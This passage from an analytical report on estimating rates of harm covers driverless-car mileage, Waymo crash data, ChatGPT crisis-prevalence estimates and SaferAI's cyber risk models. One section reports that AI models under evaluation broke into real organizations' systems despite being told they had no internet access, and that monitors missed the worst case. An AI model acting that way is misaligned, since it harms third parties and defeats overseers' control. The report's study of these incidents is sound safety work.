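The rule of three can also be used to find how long a clean record must be to support a target rate. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock (2016), makes this calculation for driverless cars. In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than this would take 275 million miles without a death, by the exact formula behind the rule of three. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

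Safe cars would often fail this test. A car exactly as safe as human drivers has a 5 percent chance of covering the distance without a death, and a car twice as safe has a 22 percent chance. A test that allows one death needs 435 million miles, and a test that allows two needs 578 million.

Answering other questions takes far more driving. Estimating a fatality rate near the human one to within 20 percent takes about 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would be expected. If a car is 20 percent safer than human drivers, it must drive 5 billion miles to have an even chance of demonstrating this at the 95 percent confidence level, and 11 billion to have an 80 percent chance.

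*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates rely on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection doesn't apply to the 275 million figure, which comes from an exact formula, and it hardly affects the estimates in billions, which assume dozens of deaths. But it matters for cars much safer than human drivers. If a car is 80 percent safer, Kalra and Paddock's bell-curve formula gives 177 million miles, which is less than the 275 million required even with no deaths. An exact calculation gives about 580 million.

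### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026 and reported a total of 271.3 million by the end of June. In those three months, it drove more than twice as far as RAND's imagined fleet would in a year.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
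|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

The first row is based on very few events. Waymo reports 55 fewer serious crashes than the benchmark predicts, a 95 percent reduction, which implies about 58 expected crashes and three actual ones. The 95 percent interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so if the human rate is exact, the reduction is between 85 and 99 percent. More data on human drivers would barely narrow this range, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small number of Waymo crashes.

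The comparison also depends on how Waymo builds the human benchmark. It starts with police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its taxis use, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most. The weighting matters because the benchmark for serious crashes is nearly four times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Even against the Phoenix figure, Waymo's overall rate would be 89 percent lower.

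Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for crashes not reported to the police, which a government estimate puts at 32 percent of injury crashes. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82 percent. Waymo makes no such correction for serious crashes or airbag deployments, which probably makes the human record look better than it is. The benchmark does not adjust for time of day. It covers all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so it is an easier standard than a sober, attentive driver.

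Mismatched units could also distort the result. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash per 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A driverless car that travels 100 miles and then hits someone else's car also has a rate of one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Comparing that with the human rate of one crash per 200 miles would make the driverless car look twice as dangerous, though its record is the same. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles for both its own cars and human drivers.

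### What the mileage says about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes because, it says, it has driven too few miles to detect a statistically significant difference from human drivers. Any fatal crashes would be among the three it counts as causing serious injury or worse. If none of the three were fatal, the 95% upper limit is 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, almost exactly the national death rate in the RAND calculation. If all three were, the limit is 2.9. Neither result would show that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers.

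The national rate is a poor benchmark because it includes freeways, country roads and motorcycles, and counts people killed instead of vehicles in fatal crashes. Waymo advises against comparing its cars with a national average. The count of three could also be too low, because Waymo takes the severity of these crashes from police reports and marks a crash as "unknown" if it cannot get the report. To match the police data, Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed to them.

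Deaths may not have fallen by the same 95 percent as serious crashes overall, because the ratio of deaths to serious crashes may differ for a new kind of driver. Estimating harms from near misses has the same problem. Waymo also simulated fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but the simulations covered only crashes that people got into, and a driverless car might cause fatal crashes of a kind that people rarely cause.

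At its recent pace of about 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would reach 580 million miles around the end of 2027. If its cars are 80 percent safer than the benchmark, that would probably be enough miles to show that they cause fewer deaths. The record would still cover many versions of the software. Waymo pools them because splitting the miles by version would leave too few crashes to compare.

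### Signs of crisis among ChatGPT users

The closest thing to a published rate for chatbots concerns users' mental health. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.07 percent of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15 percent have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 percent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, though some users fall into more than one group. The Australian Psychological Society puts the first two groups at 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week, which implies about 800 million weekly users.

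Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators at first searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for self-harm or psychological distress. A record from that period would have shown few users in crisis, even if there were many.

To produce the estimates, OpenAI described in detail what each kind of conversation looks like, asked outside clinicians to review the descriptions, and used an automated system to flag matching conversations. It calls the figures an initial analysis and warns that they may change materially as its methods improve, so a later rise or fall could reflect a change in the method.

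The rate also depends on whether users or messages are counted. Signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.07 percent of weekly users but only 0.01 percent of messages. The two figures for suicide are not comparable, because the share of messages (0.05 percent) includes implicit signs and the share of users (0.15 percent) does not. Nor does a weekly share determine the yearly one. The yearly share of users who show suicidal intent would be 0.15 percent if the same people showed it every week, but nearly 8 percent if different people did each week.

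### Why false positives dominate

Like the AI judge whose flags were mostly false alarms, a classifier that looks for a rare condition can flag more people without it than with it. Let π be the true share of users with the condition, s the share of them that the classifier catches, and f the share of everyone else that it flags by mistake. The share of users it flags is

sπ + f(1 − π).

Suppose 700 of every million users show real signs of psychosis or mania, and the classifier catches 90 percent of them, or 630. The number of false flags depends on f.

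| False-positive rate (f) | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 630 | 9,993 | 6% |
| 0.1% | 630 | 999 | 39% |
| 0.01% | 630 | 100 | 86% |

A classifier that correctly clears 99 percent of unaffected users would still be wrong in 94 percent of its flags. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and compares it to testing for a rare disease. It accepts some false positives because a stricter classifier would miss more people in danger. That is sensible for deciding whom to help, but it makes the raw number of flags a poor estimate of how many users are affected.

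In its post, OpenAI does not give the classifier's error rates or say whether it corrected the published shares for them. If 0.07 percent is the raw share of users flagged, a false-positive rate of 0.07 percent could account for all of it. With a false-positive rate of 0.05 percent and 90 percent of real cases caught, the true share would be 0.022 percent. With no false positives and half of real cases caught, it would be 0.14 percent.

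Clinicians could narrow this range by reviewing random samples of conversations. Reviewing a few hundred flagged conversations would show roughly what share of flags are correct. Finding missed cases is much harder. If the classifier misses one user in 10,000, reviewers would have to read the conversations of 10,000 unflagged users to find about one. Some cases are also hard for anyone to recognize. OpenAI notes in a later post that signs of risk can be subtle, spread across several messages or hidden in an ordinary conversation.

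In October 2026, OpenAI released its first report on how teenagers use ChatGPT. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered the release and failures of the safeguards for suicidal teenagers. A count of alerts sent to parents would leave out those failures.

### From prevalence to harm

Even a perfect count of users in crisis would not show how many people ChatGPT had harmed. Many would have been in crisis without it, and some may have turned to it because they were in crisis. It may have made some of them worse, helped others and made no difference to the rest.

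To estimate harm, an assessor would also need to know how often ChatGPT responds badly to people in crisis, and how often a bad response leads to an injury or death that would not otherwise have happened. OpenAI gives partial evidence on the first. On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, its updated model met the company's standards 91 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the previous version. The remaining 9 percent can't be used to estimate how many of the 1.2 million people receive a bad response each week, because OpenAI chose test cases that its models handled poorly, and it warns in its system card addendum that the error rates do not represent average use.

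OpenAI also estimates that bad responses to suicidal users fell by 65 percent in real use. The estimate does not include a starting rate, so the rate could have fallen from 10 to 3.5 percent, for example, or from 1 to 0.35 percent.

Nobody has published a figure for how often a bad response leads to a death. The deaths that become public are reported one at a time. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Such a case can show where the system's responses fell short, but not how often this happens or what the person would have done without the chatbot.

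Even a full count of suicides among users would not show whether a chatbot had contributed to some of them. If 10 in every 100,000 users would die by suicide each year without a chatbot, that would be 80,000 deaths among 800 million users. A chatbot that raised the risk by 1 percent would add 800 deaths a year, but nobody knows the underlying rate for its users precisely enough to detect the difference. Detecting it would require comparing similar people who did and did not use the chatbot, or who used different versions of it.

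### Break-ins that nobody noticed

Anthropic's record for its AI agents covers a different outcome, unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticizes the company for running an evaluation in which its models had "open unintended access to the internet" 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and for not noticing until a later review.

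Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) confirms both numbers but describes the first more cautiously. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs from its cybersecurity evaluations in general in which Claude *could have* obtained internet access. In three incidents, a model that had been told it was in a simulation without internet access broke into the systems of a real organization. These incidents comprised six runs, four of them against the same organization.

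Three incidents in 141,006 runs is a rate of 2.1 per 100,000. If incidents are independent, the 95 percent interval is 0.4 to 6.2 per 100,000. Counting the six runs involved instead of the three incidents gives 4.3 per 100,000, but the usual interval would be too narrow because four of those runs shared a scenario and a target and were not independent.

BTW Media argues that 141,006 is only the number of runs reviewed, and that dividing by it creates false precision because the runs differed in model, date, setup and opportunity. Those differences do limit what the rate can predict. One outside company had built all the evaluations in which the incidents occurred. If, for illustration, its evaluations made up a tenth of the runs, the rate would be about 21 per 100,000 in those and zero in the rest, and the average would be a poor forecast for either group. The average is still a fair description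 of the runs reviewed, provided that the review found every incident.

In a later assessment, Anthropic reported that its first search had missed a set of transcripts with internet access. These contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic does not give the size of the missed set. If the set was small, the rate rises to about 2.8 per 100,000, with an interval of 0.8 to 7.3.

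Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other incident as severe. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of less than 1 in 100 million, over 2,000 times lower than the first rate. The rate fell almost entirely because the denominator grew. Most of the added transcripts probably gave the model no chance to break into anything, and some recorded only part of a larger task. A developer could always lower the rate by adding runs in which the harm could not have happened.

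The wider search found all four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it can detect such incidents. But with so few cases, that result is consistent, at the 95% level, with a search that catches only 47 percent of incidents, and unknown incidents may be harder to find than known ones. The search also relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. When Anthropic tested some of its newer monitors on the incidents, they missed the worst one because the model's written reasoning led them to classify its surroundings as simulated.

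Before July 2026, this record appeared to contain no incidents. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, and the two affected organizations it initially reached had not noticed the break-ins. An assessor who assumed that all 141,006 runs were free of incidents would have set the upper limit at 3/141,006, or 2.1 per 100,000. The first review then found a rate equal to that limit, and the corrected rate was higher.

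The low rate is also weak evidence of how the models behave when an opportunity arises. Anthropic simulated the circumstances, with a faulty setup and no permitted way to complete the task. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the worst incident, took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of trials, and two newer models did so in about 30 percent. Anthropic is unsure how well these trials predict real behavior. If they are even roughly right, incidents were rare mainly because few runs presented an opportunity, and the incident rate could rise sharply if agents met such situations more often. However, the models were instructed to carry out a cyberattack and ran without the safeguards that protect released versions, so the incident rate does not apply to ordinary use.

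### The missing denominator in incident databases

Public incident databases collect reports of harm from many AI systems, but calculating a rate also requires knowing how much each system was used. Suppose a database lists 12 serious harms from one health assistant and three from another. If the first handled 600 million conversations and the second 30 million, the rates are 2 and 10 serious harms per 100 million conversations. The second assistant has fewer listed harms but five times the rate.

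Trends in crash counts can mislead in the same way. Waymo's total mileage grew by about 23 percent between the end of March and the end of June 2026. If its crash rate had stayed the same, its total number of crashes would have grown by the same percentage.

Incident databases don't record how much people use a system, because people report harms and not uses in which nothing went wrong. Usually only the developer knows that figure, and it may be commercially sensitive. Even for driverless cars, the US regulator's rule requires companies to report crashes but not mileage, which Waymo publishes voluntarily. The total number of users would not be enough to calculate the rate of a specific harm. A rate of harmful medical advice requires the number of conversations about medicine, and a rate of unauthorized payments requires the number of agent runs with access to money. Both counts must be for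 the version of the system that caused the harm.

The number of harms is unreliable too. Some harms never become known, famous products attract more reporters than obscure ones, and several reports may describe the same event. Dividing database entries by a developer's usage figures therefore gives, at best, a rough minimum for the rate of harm.

A single confirmed case shows that a harm can happen, even when the total number of uses is unknown. Detailed entries also describe how the harm happened, including which safeguard failed and what the user did next.

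## Models that break a harm into steps and estimate each one

A harm that has never happened may consist of steps that have happened before. For example, a company may never have seen its AI agent pay a million dollars to a fraudster, but it can find out how often forged invoices arrive and how often its staff approve them. A risk model estimates the likelihood of each step and combines the estimates into a probability for the whole harm.

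*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides risk modeling into scenario building, which sets out how a hazard leads to harm, and risk estimation, which assigns a likelihood and a severity to each path. It treats a benchmark score as an input to the risk model, though developers often present it as the output.

### Fault trees and event trees

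An event tree starts from an initiating event and works forward. Suppose an AI agent pays a company's invoices, and the serious harm is a payment of more than $1 million to a fraudster. Ten forged invoices of that size arrive each year. The agent accepts 5 percent of them. A second AI model checks the invoices the agent accepts and misses 5 percent of the forgeries, and the employee who gives final approval misses 10 percent of those that remain. Out of 40,000 forged invoices, the agent would stop 38,000, the checker would stop 1,900 of the remaining 2,000, and the employee would stop 90 of the last 100. The company would pay ten, or 1 in 4,000. With ten forged invoices a year, the chance of the harm in a given year is about 0.25 percent.

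A fault tree starts from the harm and works backward to its causes. An AND gate joins events that must all occur, and an OR gate joins alternatives, any one of which is enough. If the events are independent, the probabilities are

AND: p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

OR: 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₖ).

An AND gate joins the three mistakes in the invoice example. If there were also a 0.1 percent yearly chance that a thief would steal the login to the payment system, an OR gate would join the two routes, and the total yearly chance would be about 0.35 percent.

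### One cause behind several failures

Suppose that the agent and the checker run on the same underlying model, and that 2 percent of forged invoices contain wording that always causes the model to miss the forgery. On the other 98 percent, each makes independent mistakes about 3 percent of the time. Each still has an error rate of about 5 percent, so testing either one alone would give the same result as before. But together they miss 2.1 percent of forged invoices, compared with the 0.25 percent we get by multiplying their error rates. The yearly chance of the harm is about 2.1 percent, eight times the figure from the simple tree.

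Shared causes can make the risk either lower or higher than a calculation that assumes independence. If two alternative routes to a harm tend to open together, the chance that at least one opens is lower than the OR formula gives. Safeguards usually sit under an AND gate, because all of them must fail before anyone gets hurt, so ignoring their shared causes of failure underestimates the risk.

A Bayesian network can include the shared cause. It is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, and each event has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes. In the example, arrows run from the misleading wording to both the agent's mistake and the checker's. Analysts can also use the network to update probabilities as evidence comes in. Once the agent has accepted a forged invoice, the chance that the invoice contains the misleading wording rises from 2 to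 40 percent, and the chance that the checker will miss the forgery rises from 5 to 42 percent.

These tables soon become large. An event with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 rows, and someone has to fill them in. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, add that the arrows in a standard network cannot form a loop, so the network cannot directly show attackers and defenders responding to each other.

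### Reactors and the Space Shuttle

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study, known as WASH-1400, was the first large-scale use of fault and event trees. It estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but concluded that its error bounds were greatly understated. The group still thought the method was sound and wanted the commission to use it more. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary.

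Two months later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. By then, American power reactors had run for fewer than 1,000 reactor-years in total, and at the study's rate, the chance of a melt within 1,000 reactor-years was only 5 percent. One accident is weak evidence about a rate, so the melt counts against the study's figure but doesn't refute it. The study's account of causes was more accurate. It had identified small leaks and human error as important contributors, and at Three Mile Island a valve stuck open and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling.

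In 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama showed the danger of shared causes. A worker looking for air leaks with a candle set fire to the insulation around the electrical cables, and the fire disabled several safety systems at once. A tree that multiplied the failure rates of those systems would have made their joint failure look almost impossible.

The Space Shuttle offers a clearer test because it flew often enough to produce a failure rate. After the loss of Challenger in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated it, recorded estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle that ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lower ones from managers. The program lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The probability of two or more losses in that many flights would be 39 percent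 if the chance per flight were 1 in 100, compared with about one in a million if it were 1 in 100,000.

NASA analysts later recalculated the risk using what the program had learned since, and arrived at roughly 1 in 10 for the early flights and about 1 in 90 for the program's final flights. All 24 flights before Challenger's last had returned safely. If each had carried a 1 in 10 risk, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 8 percent, so a statistician looking only at the record in January 1986 could not have ruled that risk out at the 95% level. The model had become a useful source of numbers after 30 years of flights, two disasters and a great deal of inspection, none of which was available to the managers when they made their estimates.

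### SaferAI's six steps

The most detailed attempt to build such models for AI comes from SaferAI, a French nonprofit. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* sets out six steps:

1. choose a manageable set of scenarios that represent the risk;
2. break each scenario into factors that someone can estimate;
3. estimate each factor for a world without AI assistance;
4. choose measurable indicators of AI ability, such as benchmark scores;
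5. estimate how each factor changes as the indicator rises;
6. combine the estimates by simulation.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur email fraud to espionage by states. Each model has four main factors:

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

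The chance of success is itself modelled as an AND gate over the stages of an attack, meaning that every stage must succeed. Each stage's probability assumes that the previous stage succeeded, which allows for some dependence between stages.

Small changes in the factors can produce a large change in the total. Suppose 100 groups each make five attempts a year, 10 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected annual damage is $10 million. If AI raises the number of groups by 30 percent, the attempts per group by 20 percent, the chance of success by 50 percent and the damage per success by 20 percent, the expected annual damage rises to about $28 million. Errors in the factors multiply in the same way, as they do in subset simulation.

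The figures for a world without AI come from police, government and industry records and from case studies. One specialist reviewed each model. To test whether such reviews catch mistakes, SaferAI gave one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which it had falsified along with the reasons for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This is reassuring about that reviewer, but the test covered only one person, in a field with unusually good records.

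### From benchmark scores to added risk

Nobody has measured how an AI model's benchmark score affects the number of successful attacks, so SaferAI asks experts to estimate this. It uses two benchmarks of 40 tasks each. Cybench contains problems from hacking competitions, and BountyBench contains real software vulnerabilities. SaferAI ranks the tasks by difficulty and picks about five from each benchmark. For each factor, experts imagine an AI model that can reliably solve a given task but none harder, and estimate the factor's value if attackers had that model. Their estimates form a curve that relates benchmark score to the factor, such as the chance that one stage of an attack succeeds.

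Estimating each step takes a lot of work. The model of ransomware attacks on small businesses has ten factors, so each expert had to give 50 best guesses, each with a range and a reason, and then revise them after a discussion. SaferAI approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed. These experts covered only the ransomware scenario, and for the other eight scenarios Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts.

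Each run of the simulation picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values. If 1,200 of 10,000 runs exceed $1 billion, the model gives a 12 percent probability that expected annual damage exceeds $1 billion. Drawing every factor from the same expert keeps a pessimist's estimates together, which produces a wider range than mixing experts within a run and reflects their uncertainty better.

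*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* is meant to produce claims of the form "X% probability of more than $Y in annual damage", but its simulation gives the probability that expected annual damage exceeds $Y. The spread in its results reflects the experts' uncertainty about averages and leaves out variation in damage from year to year. This matters most for rare disasters. Suppose the experts all agree that a $100 billion attack has a 1 percent chance of happening each year. Expected annual damage is then $1 billion, so the simulation would give a 100 percent probability that damage exceeds $500 million, although the probability that actual damage exceeds that amount this year is only 1 percent. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer probabilities of actual damage. To produce those, the model would need a further step that simulates individual years,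 with a realistic distribution for the size of the worst losses.

### How wide the results are

In seven of the nine scenarios, estimated damage was higher with October 2025 AI, which could solve about 55 percent of Cybench tasks and 12.5 percent of BountyBench tasks, than without AI. An AI model able to solve nearly all the tasks raised the estimates further, and the estimates for that model are probably more relevant to the models of late 2026.

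In the ransomware scenario, human and simulated experts estimated the same factors, but the increase in total risk based on the human estimates was in places more than ten times larger. The two groups mostly agreed on probabilities and disagreed on quantities, such as the number of attackers. The results based on the human estimates were also so lopsided that the average increase was higher than the increase in at least three-quarters of the model's runs. A minority of very high runs pulled the average up, so someone who reports only the average from such a model is mostly reporting what the highest estimates imply.

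AI lowered the estimated damage in two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools of the time might mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But part of the fall came from how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. The estimates without AI had long upper tails, which raise an average. Their ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical, so the average fell even when the best guess hardly changed.

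Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and it isn't clear whether the estimates are too high or too low. The risk models assume that defenders add no new protection and that attackers can use all of an AI model's abilities, and both assumptions push the estimates up. The risk models also leave out attack routes that nobody listed. Engineers often allow for these with a "leak" term, a small probability that the harm happens by some other path, much like Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category. SaferAI sets this term to zero for simplicity, which pushes the estimates down.

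The number of attackers and their chance of success are also separate factors, although an easier crime should attract more criminals. Suppose 50 and 150 attacks are equally likely, as are success rates of 5 and 15 percent. The expected number of successes is 10 if the two factors vary independently, but 12.5 if the higher number of attacks always comes with the higher success rate.

### A single model: GLM-5.2

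SaferAI's nine models estimate worldwide damage at a given level of AI ability, which is not enough to give a probability for one system. In August 2026, SaferAI published a risk evaluation of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the leading American models on cyber and biology tasks. It refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or the biology tasks with possible harmful uses, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not complete the cyber benchmark on it.

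These results show what the model can do and whether it will do it. They don't give a probability of serious harm, but they would fit into SaferAI's method. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying the estimated risk by the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access to a model's abilities. That chance is close to 1 for a downloadable model that refuses nothing, but it could be much lower for a closed model with good safeguards. Two models with similar benchmark scores could therefore carry very different risks.

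The calculation would also need the share of attackers who would use this model and what they would use otherwise. Suppose AI of this ability adds $500 million to expected annual damage when every attacker uses it. If 20 percent of attackers would choose GLM-5.2, and half of them would otherwise have used something equally good, its release adds about $50 million. CAISI (2026), the US government's center for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. Whether attackers could already get the same help from Opus 4.6 also depends on how well its safeguards worked, which a comparison of abilities does not measure.

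### Reasoning from bottlenecks

An assessor who distrusts most of the numbers in a tree can concentrate on the hardest step. Suppose an attack on an electricity company has three necessary steps, with success rates of 50, 50 and 1 percent. The whole attack then succeeds once in 400 attempts. If an AI model made the two easy steps certain, the rate would rise only to 1 in 100. It would rise to 1 in 20 if the model instead helped only with the hard step, increasing that step's success rate from 1 to 20 percent.

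The chance that every step succeeds cannot exceed the chance of the least likely step, however the steps depend on each other. This upper limit holds even when the steps share a cause, whereas multiplying their separate chances can then give a figure that is too low. Identifying the least likely step also helps testers choose which ability to measure. In SaferAI's scenario of sabotage against large infrastructure, the simulated experts repeatedly said they expected little change from the AI of 2025 because it could not yet help much with the most sophisticated technical work. They expected an AI model that solved nearly all the benchmark tasks to overcome that obstacle.

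The limit applies only to the path in the tree, so it disappears if attackers can go around the hard step, because an OR gate then replaces the bottleneck. Estimating economic costs can also identify bottlenecks that probabilities miss. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a study by Rodriguez and colleagues that counts a step as a bottleneck if it takes at least 10 percent of an attack's resources, then measures how much AI reduces the step's cost. Once an expensive step becomes cheap, an attacker who could afford only one attempt may make many, even if the chance of success per attempt stays the same.

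Another way to avoid a large tree is to ask experts about the final outcome directly. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a survey by the research organization GovAI, did this for worms, which are programs that spread by themselves from one computer to another. The experts estimated the chance of at least one worm attack causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026. Their median estimate roughly tripled when they assumed that a particular AI capability became widely available. The survey gives a probability of actual losses above a named sum, which SaferAI's simulation does not. But its sample was small, and a reader who disagrees with the result has fewer intermediate numbers to dispute. The higher estimate also depends on the assumption about availability, so the risk from one AI model would further depend on whether it has the capability and whether its release makes that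 capability widely available.

### Pricing a disaster that has not happened

Insurers routinely price events with little or no loss history. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, they could not price terrorism from past claims, so modeling firms listed possible targets and kinds of attack, calculated the damage from each, and asked security specialists how likely each attack was. *Dark Speculation* proposes a similar method for AI, although it questions whether anyone can list all the possible AI disasters in advance. One group would write detailed accounts of hypothetical disasters, and insurance underwriters would attach a probability and a loss to each. The two groups would work separately because people who have just invented a vivid disaster are poor judges of how likely it is.

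Unlike most experts in a survey, underwriters have a financial reason to avoid estimates that are too low. But a premium gives only an upper limit on the insurer's estimate of the probability. An insurer that charges $2 million a year to cover a possible loss of $100 million, and intends to cover its expected claims, presumably believes the chance of the loss in a given year is at most 2 percent. Its actual estimate could be far lower, because some of the premium pays for administration and profit, and some compensates for not knowing the true risk.

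Insurers can also limit what they promise to pay. In the United States, the federal government has shared the largest terrorism losses since 2002, so the price of a terrorism policy does not reflect the full cost of the worst attacks. If thousands of customers use AI agents built on one model, a single defect could produce thousands of claims at once, and insurers are likely to exclude or cap that loss. The price of AI coverage would then contain little information about the harm that matters most.

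### Checking a model without outcomes

Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop of 22 experts to list the unsolved problems in AI risk modeling. The most basic is validation. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of floods, but AI risk models describe disasters that have not happened and that the models are meant to help prevent. Even in cybersecurity, where there are past attacks to study, estimates of the damage vary greatly between sources, and incident records often omit whether the attacker used AI. As AI becomes a normal part of cybercrime, it will also become harder to measure what attackers could do without it, so the baseline for estimating added risk will become out of date.

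The workshop's most practical suggestion was to test parts of a risk model. In a randomized trial, researchers can give an AI model to some novices and not others, then compare how many in each group complete a hacking exercise. The result can confirm or correct the estimate of one factor, such as the chance of completing a difficult step, but it doesn't measure how many criminals would make the attempt.

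Developers can also vary each input and see how much the result changes. If an input could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing the result much, nobody needs to spend money measuring it. These checks show whether a model is stable, but a stable model can still be wrong. In SaferAI's results, no single input accounted for most of the uncertainty, so better information about any one of them would leave most of the range.

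The other large gap is that most current risk models treat the factors as independent, although an AI model that is good at one stage of an attack is likely to be good at others. Including the relationships between factors adds more quantities to estimate, since five factors form ten pairs that might be related and ten factors form 45. If these new estimates are also guesses, the result may be no better. Workshop participants therefore saw a case for models with few factors.

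Participants also warned that models covering only some scenarios may give only a lower bound on the total risk. A lower bound can show that a danger is serious enough to act on, but not that a system is safe enough to release. It would be wrong to treat SaferAI's figures as a strict lower bound, because they are based on assumptions of weak defenses and full access.

Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models and comparing them, as climate scientists do. Agreement between models should raise confidence, and disagreement shows which assumptions matter. This works only to the extent that the models are independent. If two teams use the same benchmarks and consult the same few specialists, the same errors can affect both models, so their agreement should add little confidence.

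### The charge of false precision

Some workshop participants argued that detail can create a false sense of accuracy, because each additional step needs data that nobody has. A short calculation supports them. Suppose a model multiplies ten factors, and the assessor is 95 percent sure that each estimate is within a factor of two of the truth. If the errors are independent, the product could be about nine times too high or too low. If they all run in the same direction, it could be off by a factor of 1,000. Reporting the product as "$437 million" would therefore imply far more precision than the estimate has.

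SaferAI replies that vague words are worse. No later result can prove a developer wrong for saying that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime, but if a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and none appears, the modelers have to explain why. Explicit numbers also let experts find exactly where they disagree. For example, two people who both call a risk "moderate" may discover that one expects 100 attackers and the other 10,000.

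The argument about disagreement is stronger than the argument about testing because it holds even if no harm ever occurs. For example, the comparison between human and simulated experts showed that they disagreed mostly about the quantities. The argument about testing holds for common losses but not for very rare disasters, because a year without one gives little evidence about whether a very small probability estimate is correct.

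False precision comes partly from how estimates are presented, and modelers can fix that part by rounding to the nearest power of ten or reporting bands. Jackson and colleagues describe a method by Wisakanto and colleagues that reports risk levels in bands with the assumptions beside them. Rounding does not help if the range itself is too narrow, which was the Lewis group's complaint about WASH-1400. Correcting a narrow range requires wider ranges for the inputs, an allowance for paths that nobody listed, and a second calculation that assumes the errors in the factors are correlated.

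Murray and colleagues suggest using their results more to compare risks and set priorities than to estimate absolute levels of risk. An error that affects every scenario equally would cancel out in a comparison. But some errors affect only certain scenarios, as the apparent fall in the risk of espionage shows. A ranking therefore needs the same checks as the estimates it is based on.

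## Expert forecasts and how far they can be checked

When nobody can measure a step in a risk model, modelers usually ask experts to estimate it. Researchers also survey experts directly about how likely a disaster is. The answers can differ by a factor of a hundred or more, depending on who answers, what counts as a disaster and how the organizers combine the replies. Structured elicitation is meant to make the estimates less arbitrary. In its most demanding form, the organizers test the experts before using their answers.

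### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at TU Delft, set out the best-known method of this kind in the 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. Each expert answers the questions of interest and ten or more "seed" questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For an agent that pays invoices, a seed question might be how many of last month's payments the staff had to correct. For each question, the expert gives three values, which they think the true answer has a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance of falling below, respectively.

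The three values divide the possible answers into four ranges, with probabilities of 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent. With 20 seed questions, the true answers should fall into these ranges about 1, 9, 9 and 1 times. If sᵢ is the share of true answers that fell into range i and pᵢ is the range's stated probability, the mismatch is

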